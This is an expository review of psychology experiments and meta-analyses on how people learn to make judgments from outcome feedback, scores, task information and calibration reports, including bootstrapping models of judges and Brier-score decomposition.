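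Participants classified the same discs in both versions, and a high or low tone indicated whether each answer was right. In the predictable version, most of the exceptions were close to the boundary between the categories, where discs were hard to classify. In the unpredictable version, the exceptions were spread at random, so a disc that looked like an obvious A was as likely to be an exception as a borderline disc was.

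Eighty students each completed 600 trials. These were their results in the last 100:

| Best rule | Predictable exceptions | Unpredictable exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Width only | 73% correct | 57% correct |
| Width and angle | 68% correct | 58% correct |

Guessing would give 50%. In each group with unpredictable exceptions, at least seven of the 20 students seemed to be guessing, compared with one in each of the other groups.

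Part of the gap could arise because people sometimes misperceive which side of the boundary a disc is on, which gives them an advantage when the exceptions are close to the boundary. Ashby and Vucovich calculated that this advantage would be less than four percentage points. In their second experiment, with 101 people and no discs near the boundary, most people with unpredictable exceptions again learned little or nothing.

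The result is hard to explain with standard theories of learning by reward, in which how much a learner changes depends on the difference between the actual and expected reward. Ashby and Vucovich argue that these theories predict no harm from unpredictable exceptions, and perhaps even better learning. The exceptions make rewards more surprising, but four out of five rewards still favour the correct answer. People may instead treat a miss on an obvious case as strong evidence against their rule, but easily excuse a miss on a borderline case.

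People can sometimes learn despite unpredictable exceptions. When there are only a few cues and each has two possible values, the same combinations come up many times, though even a familiar one may turn out differently than the learner expects. Edgell and Castellan found in 1973 that people could learn such tasks, even when they had to use the pattern of two cues together. Perhaps it helps to see the outcome of the same combination many times.

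### Scores instead of answers

When a question has only two possible answers, people who learn they were wrong also learn the right answer. But if the answer is a number, a low score shows only that their judgment was poor, not whether it was too high or too low. A language model trained by reward similarly receives a score, not the correct answer.

*The Impact of Evaluative Feedback on Learning and Performance* (Rose, 1974), a master's thesis at Georgia Tech, comes close to testing what people learn from outcomes alone. Twenty students predicted daily changes in the stock market from the forecasts of three imaginary experts. The best expert's forecasts correlated 0.90 with the actual changes, and the other two experts' 0.63 and 0.67. All students made 40 predictions without feedback. For the next 40, five students saw the actual change after each prediction, while the others heard only how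 good their prediction was, on a scale of two, three or five grades. Rose expected scales with more grades to help more.

| Feedback in the second half | Achievement in first half | Achievement in second half |
|---|---|---|
| Actual change | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Good or bad | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Good, fair or bad | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Five grades, from very good to very bad | 0.87 | 0.71 |

All three groups that received grades got worse, and the groups that received more grades declined more. The students had done well without feedback, probably because the forecasts were already on the right scale and even a plain average was fairly accurate. The students became less consistent once the grades began. Across all 20 students, achievement in the second half was closely related to consistency and much less so to matching. Rose suggests that the students abandoned good strategies after receiving bad grades.

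These results are only suggestive because each group had just five students. The grading was also very harsh. Market changes had a standard deviation of about 10 points, but a student in the two-grade group had to be within 2 points to get a "good". Even someone using the best weighted sum would have received a "bad" about half the time. The three-grade group had a stricter standard for "good", within 1 point, so the number of grades may not have caused the decline. Rose recommended repeating the experiment with milder grading.

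Hogarth and colleagues later studied severity directly, in a larger experiment with 121 people. Participants saw a number, $W$, and chose another number between 1 and 1,000. The correct choice was close to $20W - 1{,}020$, with a little randomness. Participants did not know this, and the computer did not tell them the correct choice. It gave them a score of

$$500 - a \times (\text{error})^2$$

where $a$ was 0.01 for lenient scoring, 0.05 for intermediate scoring and 0.50 for severe scoring. They also saw two other numbers that could help them if they worked out what the numbers meant.

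| Error | Lenient score | Intermediate score | Severe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 499 | 495 | 450 |
| 50 | 475 | 375 | −750 |
| 100 | 400 | 0 | −4,500 |

Someone who receives a score of −750 cannot tell whether the choice was far off or the scoring is harsh. Students have the same problem with a low mark from an unfamiliar teacher. But lenient scoring gives good and mediocre choices almost the same score.

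Intermediate scoring worked best, with an average error of 106 in the second round of 30 trials, compared with 150 for lenient scoring and 161 for severe scoring. But even 106 is only slightly better than the average error of about 110 that someone would have had by ignoring $W$ and choosing 380 every time. People with severe scoring also varied their choices the most, as they would if they kept abandoning their strategies.

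Half of the participants could earn up to five dollars, depending on their average score. This incentive reduced the average error over both rounds from 211 to 141 when scoring was lenient, but made no clear difference when scoring was intermediate or severe.

Hogarth and colleagues had predicted this pattern from two opposing effects. More severe scoring makes it easier to see which choices are better, but it also produces more bad scores, which encourage people to change strategy too often. In a later experiment, they changed the conditions to remove the harmful effect, and people then did better as the scoring became more severe.

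## What people learn when told how the cues relate to the outcome

A learner who sees only outcomes or scores has to work out how well each cue predicts the outcome. In 1965, Todd and Hammond tested whether giving learners this information directly helps. They gave 72 students the task with a circle, a chord and a pointer on each card. One group saw the number on the back of the card after each estimate. Another received "lens model feedback", which let students compare how much they had relied on each cue with how well it predicted the number. A third group received both. According to Holzworth, lens model feedback helped more than seeing the outcomes, and students who received both did no better than those who received only lens model feedback.

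Newton reported a similar experiment in the same year. People predicted students' grade averages from four cues. In five conditions, they learned how well their predictions had correlated with the actual averages. Some also saw each cue's *validity*, meaning its correlation with the outcome, or how much they had relied on each cue, or both. Accuracy improved only in the three conditions that included the validities. Knowing their overall accuracy was apparently not enough for people to improve.

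Wigton and colleagues later used the method to teach medical students to diagnose urinary tract infections. A computer simulated cases, estimated how much weight each student gave each finding, and displayed these weights next to the correct ones. These students learned to diagnose more accurately than students who were told only whether each diagnosis was right. In a similar earlier experiment, students who saw only outcomes moved their weights for the most important findings partway toward the correct values but hardly changed the others.

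### Which part of the feedback helps

Todd and Hammond's students saw the correct weights and their own weights together, so either could have caused the improvement. Nystedt and Magnusson separated the two in a small 1973 experiment, in which 12 students judged the achievement of 30 others from five test results. The judges were more accurate when they knew the validity of each test. Information about their own weights and overall accuracy did not improve their judgments further.

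In 1989 Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor reviewed the research on cognitive feedback, which they divided into task information, cognitive information and functional validity information. They concluded that task information seemed to be responsible for the improvements in judgment. Balzer and colleagues tested this in 1992 by asking 133 students to predict how many games major league baseball teams would win. A week later the students came back and repeated the task. Before they did, some got task information alone, some cognitive information alone, some both, some all three types, and some no feedback.

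All three groups that received task information did better than the group without feedback, but students who received only cognitive information did not. Adding the other types of feedback to task information did not improve performance further. The groups did not differ in how understandable or helpful they found their feedback, so asking students how helpful it was would not have shown which type worked.

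The experiment had about 27 students per group, so it could have missed a small benefit from cognitive information. Balzer, Hammer and colleagues (1994), in *Effects of cognitive feedback components, display format, and elaboration on performance*, repeated the experiment with 323 students and again found that task information was necessary for improvement. It made little difference whether the feedback used numbers or graphs, or how elaborate it was.

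Cognitive information may help so little partly because people already have a fair idea of how they weight the cues, as Brehmer and Qvarnström's students did. It may still help people who know the correct weights and can compare their own with them. In a 1976 experiment with 160 students by Schmitt, Coyle and King, information about students' own weights improved achievement only when they also had task information and the outcome was highly predictable.

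### Better weights or more consistent judgments

Task information could improve matching, consistency or both. Durbin found that students who could use the full set of feedback in the job-screening task did better on both measures, but this doesn't show which part of the feedback was responsible. Schmitt, Coyle and King varied the parts separately and found that task information improved matching and outcome feedback reduced consistency.

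Steinmann found in 1974 that task information improved both matching and consistency compared with outcome feedback, though two of the three groups had only four people. An effect on consistency is plausible because someone who knows the correct weights has less reason to change them after an error. But seeing outcomes may still lead people to change them. In a 1976 experiment by Holzworth and Doherty, people who saw outcomes did no better when they also received lens model feedback. Two other groups saw no outcomes and received either lens model feedback or the rule's predicted value. Their consistency rose sharply, and their achievement rose with it.

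People can improve their matching much only if their weights are poor to begin with. Peterson's participants had little to gain because they had already learned nearly the right weights from outcomes. Harder tasks leave more room for improvement. In a 1976 experiment by Lindell, feedback about the cues had the largest advantage over outcome feedback in the most complex task.

The contrast was especially clear in Hoffman, Earle and Slovic's task with sine curves. People learned almost nothing from outcomes, but they learned effectively from computer displays that showed how the task worked and how they were responding to it. They also learned when they could adjust the cues themselves and hear the criterion rise or fall as the pitch of a tone. In 1976 Steinmann gave 24 students statistical information about three tasks, the hardest of which combined a falling straight line, a U-shaped curve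 and an inverted U. Students did well on all three tasks, and those who also received statistics about their own performance did no better.

Task information can fail if it leaves out something the learner needs. Castellan describes an experiment by Hammond in which the cues had curved relations to the outcome. People did not benefit from knowing each cue's correlation with the outcome, but they did better with graphs or verbal descriptions. A correlation measures how closely a relation follows a straight line. A cue with a U-shaped relation to the outcome can therefore predict it perfectly and still have a correlation of zero, and someone who sees only the correlation will ignore the cue.

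Task information may not help when cues are highly correlated. In 1977 Schmitt, Coyle and Saari gave 160 students a task with such cues, in which three common measures of a cue's importance suggested different strategies. Students who received no task information had slightly better matching than students who received any of the three measures. Better weights probably could not have improved judgments much because the cues were so strongly correlated.

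### Yes/no cues

Most of these experiments used numerical cues and outcomes. When Castellan used cues and outcomes with only two values, extra feedback did not help. His 972 students, in 32 groups, saw a square or a triangle made of vertical or horizontal bars and predicted whether a left or right arrow would follow. In one task, one cue was useless and the other had a validity of 0.64. In the other task, the validities were 0.36 and 0.60.

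Besides seeing the outcomes, most students received messages about the correct weights, their own weights, both, or their percentage of correct predictions. In the last 100 trials, students did about equally well whichever messages they received:

| Messages | One useful cue | Two useful cues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% correct | 71% correct |
| Correct weights | 74% | 69% |
| Own weights | 74% | 70% |
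| Both sets of weights | 72% | 69% |
| Percentage correct | 74% | 71% |

The best possible strategy would have been right about 82% of the time in the first task and 80% in the second. Castellan concluded that none of the messages improved performance and that all except the percentage messages made it worse. But the percentage of correct predictions did not differ systematically between types of message. The differences were in how often students chose the more likely arrow for each combination of cues, and these differences faded by the last 100 trials. So the evidence that the messages didn't help is stronger than the evidence that they made performance worse.

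*The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning* (2009) offers an explanation for the contrast with numerical tasks. In three experiments with yes/no tasks, feedback could be effective if it helped people infer a cue's *polarity*, which is the outcome that each value of the cue predicts. Castellan's messages gave each weight only as a decimal, so a student who read that the direction of the bars had a weight of 0.600 learned that direction mattered, but not whether vertical bars meant left or right. With a numerical cue such as a test score, people can usually guess that a higher score predicts a better result.

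Participants in the 2009 experiments seem to have used polarity by adding up what the cues suggested, even though the tasks did not follow an additive rule. Information about polarity can therefore help people find a good approximation without teaching them exactly how the task works.

Polarity probably doesn't explain all of Castellan's results, because his students also saw the outcomes and could learn the polarity from them. In the task with one useful cue, students who received no messages chose the more likely arrow on about 88% of the last 100 trials, so they clearly knew the cue's polarity.

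In the task with two useful cues, the weights may have misled students. The best strategy was always to follow the stronger cue, even when the weaker one disagreed. When the cues disagreed in the last 100 trials, students without messages followed the stronger cue about 74% of the time, compared with about 70% for students who saw the correct weights and 68% for those who saw both sets. These gaps are small and could be due to chance. Still, a student who reads that a cue has a weight of 0.36 may reasonably think it should sometimes decide the answer. Even a weak cue should shift an estimate a little when the answer is a number, but it should never have changed the prediction in this yes/no task.

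### Giving the answer away

It may seem obvious that people do better with task information, since it gives them the results of a regression, while students who see only outcomes have to do the equivalent of one themselves. The experiments therefore don't show that people learn faster from descriptions than from experience when both require them to discover the same thing. But they do show that people can use the weights when someone provides them, so when the outcomes contain enough information, much of the difficulty must be in working the weights out.

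People who know how the cues relate to the outcome also don't always use that knowledge well. In a 1977 experiment by Lindberg and Brehmer, some students could see how the outcome was distributed for every combination of cue values, and could choose which cases to examine. They used the best rules but applied them imperfectly. Sniezek and Reeves went further in 1986 by showing students the average past outcome for the current value of the only cue. This greatly improved the students' predictions, but their judgments were still scattered around the average.

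A more serious objection is that if someone knows the correct weights, a computer can apply them with perfect consistency. With the correct weights but the same inconsistency as before, the student in the job-screening example would reach an achievement of only 0.67, compared with 0.82 for the formula alone. If accuracy is all that matters and the cues are already recorded as numbers, using the formula is better than training the student. Training makes more sense for people who have to judge without a computer, or who may notice something the formula leaves out. For example, a doctor might see that a patient looks much sicker than the test results suggest.

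### Finding the correct weights

In most of these experiments, psychologists know the correct cue weights because they wrote the formula linking the cues to the outcome. Elsewhere, someone has to estimate the weights. Wigton limited his claim about teaching diagnosis to judgments for which the correct weights are known.

An organisation with good records can estimate cue weights from past outcomes and teach them to many people, so each learner doesn't have to collect and analyse the outcomes. But if it uses too few cases, the precise numbers it teaches may reflect random error. Some of Castellan's messages used only the last 20 trials. With 20 trials, the estimated validity of a useless cue has a standard error of about 0.22, so a message could easily suggest that the cue was worth using. Castellan thought this variability might explain why the short-term messages were associated with poor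 performance.

Experts can also describe how they make their judgments, but this may help learners less than a statistical analysis of those judgments. In a 1970 experiment by Summers, Taliaferro and Fletcher, 96 students learned to predict another person's judgments about economic and social growth in poor countries. Students who were first told how much weight that person gave each cue, as estimated by regression, learned to predict the judgments quite accurately. Those who started with the person's own description, in words or numbers, did worse. Even a perfect description of an expert's weights would only teach students to judge like the expert, including any mistakes.

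### Misleading labels

People may also fail to use correct information if it conflicts with what they expect. In 1971 Miller asked 444 people to predict the examination results of 90 students from three cues: a mid-term test, an essay, and a test of how calm the students were in examinations. The participants were 49 clinicians, 49 statisticians and 346 first-year university students. Miller told all of them how strongly each cue correlated with the results.

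The cues had their real names in only one of the nine conditions, and false names or none in the others. Everyone except the statisticians did worse when the names suggested relations that conflicted with the correlations than when the two agreed. The statisticians were also the most accurate group overall. They may have found it easier to rely on a correlation that seemed implausible, though the experiment doesn't show whether their training was the reason.

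Names can also make task information unnecessary. In a 1981 experiment by Adelman with 60 students, outcome feedback worked as well as cognitive feedback when the content of the task suggested the right relations. When the content suggested no relations, cognitive feedback worked better, even if the cues predicted the outcome perfectly.

In his 1977 dissertation, Adelman had also tested names that suggested the wrong relations between the cues and the outcome. Achievement was then as low with cognitive feedback as with outcome feedback, but cognitive feedback regained its advantage when he took steps to keep participants motivated. Further experiments showed that its effectiveness also depended on whether people found it credible. Misleading names can therefore weaken the effect of task information, but motivated learners who trust the information may overcome the misleading names.

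### Instruction and feedback

Before students rate any applicants, an experimenter can tell them in the instructions that the committee gives half the weight to experience, because this fact doesn't depend on their ratings. In 1972 the Swedish psychologist Mats Björkman called task information given this way *feedforward*, to distinguish it from feedback, and argued that researchers should study how the two interact. He also distinguished what people know about a task from the policy they use to make predictions.

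Cognitive information and functional validity information can only be given as feedback, because they describe judgments the learner has already made. Balzer and colleagues' results therefore suggest that a teacher could have provided the useful part of "cognitive feedback" before the learner made any judgments.

Instructions have to be specific and understandable. Sniezek, Dudycha and Schmitt (1978) gave 60 students two cues that were both negatively related to the outcome, a kind of relation people often struggle to learn. Increasingly detailed explanations greatly improved achievement, and students who received a thorough explanation could use the negative rule immediately. But in a 1981 experiment by Hendrix and Dudycha with 150 people, instructions about correlations and validities did not help those without statistical training improve.

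General information about chance seems to be much less useful, even when it goes beyond telling people that a task is probabilistic. In 1976 Brehmer and Kuylenstierna told some of 32 students how large their errors would be if they used the best strategy, but not what that strategy was. These students did worse than those who were not told.

Feedback can improve or worsen people's judgment even after they receive good instructions. In a 1977 experiment by Howson, a computer first gave everyone complete instructions. Some people then received no feedback, some saw outcomes that included random variation, and some received "calculated" feedback, apparently the value the rule gave without that variation. Those with calculated feedback did best, and those who saw the random outcomes did worst. When people who had received no feedback began to see the random outcomes, they performed worse but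 thought they were becoming more accurate.

Feedback can also remind people of instructions they have failed to follow. Johnson (1990), in *The Effects of Outcome and Process Feedback on Performance*, studied this for NASA with a simulator of the space shuttle's robotic arm, which tested a practical skill rather than prediction from cues. Fifty-four students each made six attempts, of up to ten minutes, to grab a payload in space and put it in the shuttle's cargo bay. They could all consult the 27 rules at any time.

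After each of the first four attempts, students in the outcome group received the list of rules and heard only that they had made different types of errors. Students in the process group heard which rules they had broken and how to avoid breaking them again. The process group made fewer errors than the outcome group over the next four attempts but did not get closer to the payload. On the second attempt, four students in the outcome group grabbed the payload, while nobody in the process group did.

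No one received feedback after the fifth attempt, and on the sixth the two groups did about equally well. Johnson had reasoned beforehand that learning should last after feedback stops, while extra motivation should fade. The specific feedback may therefore have helped students avoid errors for a while without teaching them much that lasted, though a single attempt by 27 students in each group is a weak test.

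The effects of task information may last longer when people practise using it. In Steinmann's 1974 study, participants learned a series of eight tasks. Those who had received lens model feedback, which included the correct weights, later made better use of outcome feedback.

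## Results pooled across studies of human learners

Many of the experiments described so far had only a few dozen participants, and no two used quite the same task. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies statistically, which can show whether a pattern holds beyond one laboratory. The most relevant one, by Karelaia and Hogarth, covers five decades of lens model studies. Their February 2007 working paper includes 259 task environments from 78 papers, and their 2008 article includes 249 from 86. The main conclusion about feedback in both is that information about the task works best. The figures below come from the working paper.

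### Average performance

An environment is one task performed by one group of people, so a single paper could supply several. The average group had 19 people. Karelaia and Hogarth compared group averages because few papers gave results for individuals.

| Measure | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Matching ($G$) | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Consistency ($R_s$) | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Predictability of the task ($R_e$) | 0.79 | 0.81 |
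| Matching × consistency | 0.66 | 0.73 |

The last row shows how well people did regardless of how predictable their task was. If $C$ is zero, this measure equals achievement divided by $R_e$. Peterson's participants, who learned three cues well from outcomes alone, scored about 0.85.

Across all environments, predictability had almost no correlation with matching (−0.01) or consistency (0.08). By contrast, people in Uhl's experiment used the cues less as outcomes became more random, and people in field studies were more consistent when the environment was more predictable.

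The number of cues mattered more. Matching averaged 0.88 with two or three cues and 0.71 with more than three. Every field study had more than three cues, but only about a quarter of the laboratory environments did.

### Gains with each kind of feedback

Some studies let people learn over several blocks of trials and reported results for the first and last blocks. These environments had 103 learning trials on average, and matching times consistency rose by 0.20, from 0.51 to 0.71. The gains varied with the kind of feedback:

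| Feedback | Environments | Starting level | Gain | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| Outcome feedback | 92 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| Cognitive information | 25 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| Task information | 19 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

In the table, groups given task information improved the most, but they only caught up with the groups given outcome feedback. Groups without feedback finished highest, which at face value suggests that people do best without it.

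These raw gains are misleading because the groups started at different levels. A group that starts at 0.35 has more room to improve than one that starts at 0.53. If it started low partly by chance, it will tend to do better later whatever feedback it gets. Researchers may also have chosen harder tasks for experiments on task information, since people who can quickly learn a task from outcomes have little to gain from task information.

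Karelaia and Hogarth therefore used regressions to predict each environment's gain from its starting level, its feedback and other features such as the number of cues and learning trials. They had enough data for 91 environments and ran the regression in three ways. A starting level 0.10 lower went with an extra gain of 0.03 to 0.06. By that estimate, the low starting level of the groups with task information explains 0.05 to 0.10 of the 0.18 difference in gain between them and the groups with outcome feedback.

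With these controls, task information was associated with an extra gain of 0.08 to 0.12, which was statistically significant in all three regressions. Outcome feedback and cognitive information had no significant effect.

Karelaia and Hogarth ran the same regressions on gains in achievement, or accuracy, using 98 environments, and found no significant effect of any kind of feedback. Task information may still improve accuracy. If it raises the product of matching and consistency by 0.10 in a task with average predictability, achievement should rise by only about 0.08, which is harder to detect. But the claim that task information works best is based on how well people used the cues, and the pooled data do not confirm it for accuracy.

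### Weaknesses of the comparison

The regressions compare studies, not people who did the same task with different feedback, so they can control for the number of cues but not for everything that made one researcher's task harder than another's. Balzer and colleagues' experiments are better evidence on this point because their groups all predicted the same baseball results. The pooled results agree with those experiments and cover a much wider range of tasks.

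Environments from the same paper also tend to be similar, so 259 environments provide less evidence than 259 separate studies would. Karelaia and Hogarth say that their environments are not a random sample, and they treat their significance tests only as rough guides.

Only ten environments had no feedback, so it is hard to say whether outcome feedback is better or worse than none. Still, the gain of 0.28 in those environments shows that people can improve through practice alone. They may settle on a rule and apply it more regularly, as Brehmer and Lindberg's participants did once feedback stopped. So when a study measures people before and after feedback without a comparison group, some of the improvement that appears to come from feedback would have happened anyway.

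Highly correlated cues were also less common in the laboratory. They appeared in about half of the field environments but only 8% of the laboratory environments where people could learn. This difference may matter a great deal. When cues were highly correlated, the product of matching and consistency averaged 0.83 in environments where people could learn and 0.46 in those where they could not. When cues were uncorrelated, the averages were 0.73 and 0.72.

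The comparison for highly correlated cues covers only 25 environments, which come from different studies. A preliminary analysis by Karelaia and Hogarth suggested that task information is more likely to help when cues are correlated, but Schmitt, Coyle and Saari found no benefit from it in a task with highly correlated cues.

### Feedback on other kinds of task

Research on other tasks includes many more comparisons with people who received no feedback. Kluger and DeNisi's *Feedback Interventions* (1998) discusses their 1996 meta-analysis of 607 comparisons between people who received information about their performance and people who did not. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations, enough for the average person with feedback to do better than about 66% of people without it. But in more than a third of the comparisons, people with feedback did worse.

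Chance can explain some of these negative results. If feedback always had a true benefit of 0.41 standard deviations and each group had 20 people, about 10% of comparisons would still be negative. Chance alone would make more than a third negative only if each group had two or three people, so feedback probably did harm in many cases.

Kluger and DeNisi think that feedback can hurt performance by drawing people's attention from the task to themselves. They found that feedback helped less when it included praise or destructive criticism, both of which are likely to make people think about themselves. Whether the feedback reported success or failure made no difference on average. Feedback helped more when people also had goals to work towards. It helped less when the task was complex or unfamiliar, although people may need feedback most on such tasks.

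This theory is mainly about motivation. It might partly explain why Rose's students got worse when graded harshly, though Rose suggested they had abandoned good strategies. Kluger and DeNisi leave effects on learning aside, but they mention in a note that feedback has sometimes harmed learning in judgment tasks.

Their definition of feedback covers outcome feedback and information about overall accuracy, but not a plain statement of how much weight each cue deserves, because that describes the task rather than the person's performance. The cases where feedback did harm are therefore a reason for caution about telling people how they did, but they provide little evidence about the risks of task information.

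More recent reviews have found similar average benefits in education. *The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020) pooled 435 studies with more than 61,000 participants and found an average effect of 0.48 standard deviations. The effects varied widely and depended heavily on how much information the feedback contained. *A meta-analysis of the effects of context, content, and task factors* (Brummer, de Boer and colleagues, 2024) found an average effect of 0.41 for 116 interventions that delivered feedback digitally.

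Some of the studies that Wisniewski and colleagues included had no control group and only compared students before and after feedback, so practice may explain part of the gains. School exercises usually have a right answer that does not depend on chance. These averages are therefore a poor guide to how much people learn from uncertain outcomes.

### Replacing judges with models of themselves

People also lose accuracy by applying their own rules inconsistently, and regression can remove this inconsistency without any feedback. For example, an analyst fits a regression to an employer's ratings of past applicants, then uses the formula to rate new ones. The formula has the employer's own weights, including any wrong ones, but it always gives the same rating to applicants with the same scores. Psychologists call this *bootstrapping*, which is unrelated to the statistical resampling method of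 the same name.

In the lens model equation, the formula's achievement is $G R_e$, because its consistency is 1 and it ignores whatever the weighted sum leaves out. Its advantage over the person is

$$G R_e - r_a = G R_e (1 - R_s) - C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}.$$

The first term is what the formula gains from perfect consistency, and the second is what it loses by ignoring the extra knowledge that $C$ measures. With the average values from Karelaia and Hogarth's environments, the first term is about 0.13. A person would need a $C$ of about 0.35 to match the formula, but the average was 0.05.

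The formulas averaged an achievement of 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the people they were based on. They also did better on average in every category of task and judge that Karelaia and Hogarth examined, but by only 0.01 in environments with expert judges, where $C$ averaged 0.17. Experts may have known useful things that the formulas left out.

Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, repeated this comparison using 35 studies in which people had no feedback or opportunity to learn. The formula was more accurate than the person in 42 of 52 tasks, with an average advantage of 0.07. The average advantage was 0.12 over novices and 0.03 over experts, but they found no clear evidence that expertise made a difference.

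There were exceptions. In one study of temperature and rainfall forecasts, the forecasters and their formulas were equally accurate. In Grebstein's study of IQ estimates from the Rorschach test, the clinicians beat their formulas by 0.14 or more.

Both meta-analyses measured a formula's accuracy on the same cases researchers had used to fit it. Karelaia and Hogarth point out that a proper test of such a formula requires new cases.

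The formula contains no information about the cues that the person lacks. When it outperforms the person, it does so by removing variation in their judgments that did more harm than good. If people usually departed from their own rules for good reasons, $C$ would be higher and the formulas would outperform them less often.

Inconsistency may lower the typical group's achievement more than wrong weights do. With the median values in the first table and a $C$ of zero, achievement would be 0.61. Perfect consistency would raise it to 0.74, and perfect weights would raise it to 0.67. With the mean values, the two improvements would be almost equal, because a minority of groups had very poor matching, as people did in Hoffman's task with sine curves.

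These differences in consistency seem to persist with practice. Karelaia and Hogarth found a correlation of 0.74 between consistency in the first and last blocks of trials. They take this to mean that people who start out more consistent stay ahead. Because the figures are group averages, the correlation could also mean that some tasks are harder to judge consistently than others.

Bootstrapping improves achievement by about as much as the regressions suggest task information might, but the two correct different faults. Task information can correct the weights a person gives the cues, provided someone already knows the right weights. Bootstrapping keeps the person's weights and requires only a record of the cues and the person's judgments, so it is most useful when nobody knows the outcomes, as when an employer has not yet seen how any of its hires performed. With good records of outcomes,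 an analyst could fit the formula to the outcomes instead, which in Karelaia and Hogarth's environments would have raised the formula's average achievement from 0.64 to 0.79.

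## Feedback on confidence and on the procedure of judgment

The studies that Karelaia and Hogarth pooled measured how closely people's judgments followed the outcomes, but not whether people knew how much to trust those judgments. When people state probabilities, a teacher can show them how well their confidence matches the outcomes. An employer can also assess how people reached their judgments, regardless of the results.

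### Building a calibration report

To build a calibration report, an analyst sorts a person's forecasts by stated probability and counts how often the event happened in each group. For example, if Dana states the probability that each of 100 new employees will stay for a year, the analyst groups the employees by that probability and counts how many in each group stayed.

| Stated probability | Employees | Stayed | Share who stayed |
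|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| 30% | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 70% | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| 100% | 20 | 16 | 80% |

A calibration graph plots the last column against the first. Perfect calibration gives a diagonal line, but Dana's line is flatter because her forecasts are too extreme. On average she was 78% confident in the result she thought more likely, and she was right 66% of the time, counting each 50% forecast as half right. Her overconfidence is therefore 12 percentage points.

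The report can also split the Brier score into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (f_k - d_k)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (d_k - \bar d)^2 \;+\; \bar d(1-\bar d)$$

Here $f_k$ is the stated probability in group $k$, $n_k$ is the number of forecasts in the group, and $d_k$ is the share of those events that happened. $N$ is the total number of forecasts, and $\bar d$ is the share of all the events that happened. The first term measures miscalibration and the second measures discrimination. The third term depends only on how common the event is, so the forecaster can't change it. Dana's score is 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.25, or 0.23.

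If Dana had stated the percentages in the last column, her score would have been 0.21. To improve on that, she would have to get better at telling who will stay, and the report contains nothing about the cues that could help her.

A report also needs many forecasts. If each employee in the 70% row had a 70% chance of staying, 12 or fewer of the 20 would stay about 23% of the time, so that row alone is weak evidence of overconfidence. The four people who left after Dana was certain they would stay are much stronger evidence.

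### Training people to state better probabilities

In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), *Training for calibration*, people completed 11 sessions of 200 probability judgments and received detailed feedback after each session. Their judgments improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions had the same result. The training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of the participants already used probabilities well on some tasks before training.

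Benson and Önkal (1992), in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, compared types of feedback. People made 55 forecasts about football games in each of four sessions and received feedback before each of the last three. Feedback on calibration improved calibration, mainly by reducing overconfidence, but did not improve discrimination. Feedback on discrimination, which doesn't tell a forecaster which team will win, improved neither calibration nor discrimination.

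Unlike these experiments, Stone and Opel's *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (2000) compared calibration reports with information about the task. Its participants were 84 students who knew little about art history. They saw 100 slides of artworks and stated the probability that each work came from the later of two periods. After a 45-minute training session, they judged another 100. Half of the slides in each set were hard, meaning that between 30% and 70% of students in an earlier test had identified the period correctly.

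During the training session, one group received personal calibration graphs and a few minutes of advice, mainly about avoiding extreme probabilities. Another group heard a lecture on the typical features of each period, which is a form of task information. The rest received no training. These were the results before and after the session:

| Slides and training | Overconfidence (percentage points) | Discrimination (higher is better) | Correct answers |
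|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, calibration report | 19 → 11 | 0.048 → 0.039 | 56% → 58% |
| Hard, lecture | 18 → 18 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 57% → 71% |
| Hard, no training | 19 → 17 | 0.055 → 0.056 | 58% → 60% |
| Easy, calibration report | 4 → −2 | 0.106 → 0.116 | 73% → 75% |
| Easy, lecture | 4 → 11 | 0.109 → 0.141 | 74% → 81% |
| Easy, no training | 5 → 2 | 0.112 → 0.135 | 75% → 79% |

The calibration report reduced overconfidence and the lecture improved discrimination, but neither did both. Both benefits were clearest on the hard slides. On the easy slides, neither group improved significantly more than the students without training.

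The lecture also made students more overconfident on the easy slides, where it raised their accuracy by 7 percentage points but their confidence by about 14. Stone and Opel suggest that this happened because the lecturer presented the features as firm rules and students had no way to know how much they had learned. Even so, the lecture group had the best average Brier score on both sets of slides after training. On the hard slides, it was the only group whose Brier score improved significantly more than the untrained group's.

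The students with calibration reports improved mainly by avoiding extreme forecasts. Most of their later forecasts were between 30% and 70%. This may explain why Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants learned so quickly, since "be less extreme" is simple advice. It may also explain why training does not always carry over, because advice that suits hard questions can make people too cautious on easier ones. Stone and Opel's students, for example, became slightly underconfident on the easy slides.

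A computer could make the same kind of correction without training anyone. For example, it could replace Dana's "100%" with 80% if 80% of the employees she had given 100% in the past stayed. As with bootstrapping, the correction would need testing on new cases. It would not help Dana distinguish between two employees she gave the same probability.

### Other ways to correct confidence

People can sometimes correct their confidence from outcomes alone. Stone and Opel describe a 1987 experiment by Arkes and colleagues in which people answered five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. Those who were then told the right answers were slightly underconfident on the next 30 questions, while the others were overconfident. In a 1997 experiment by Stankov and Crawford, however, outcome feedback on a vocabulary test made people more overconfident. Stone and Opel think the effect depends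 on whether the outcomes give people an accurate idea of how well they are doing.

Önkal and Muradoğlu (1995) gave people feedback on their stock-price forecasts. Calibration improved with every type, including simple outcome feedback, but forecasting skill improved only when people received a performance report or saw the outcomes in the same format as their forecasts.

Changing how people reach an answer can help too. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, suspected that people become overconfident because they look for evidence that supports the answer they have chosen. Asking people to list reasons for and against each possible answer before choosing one made their confidence more accurate, without requiring a record of past forecasts.

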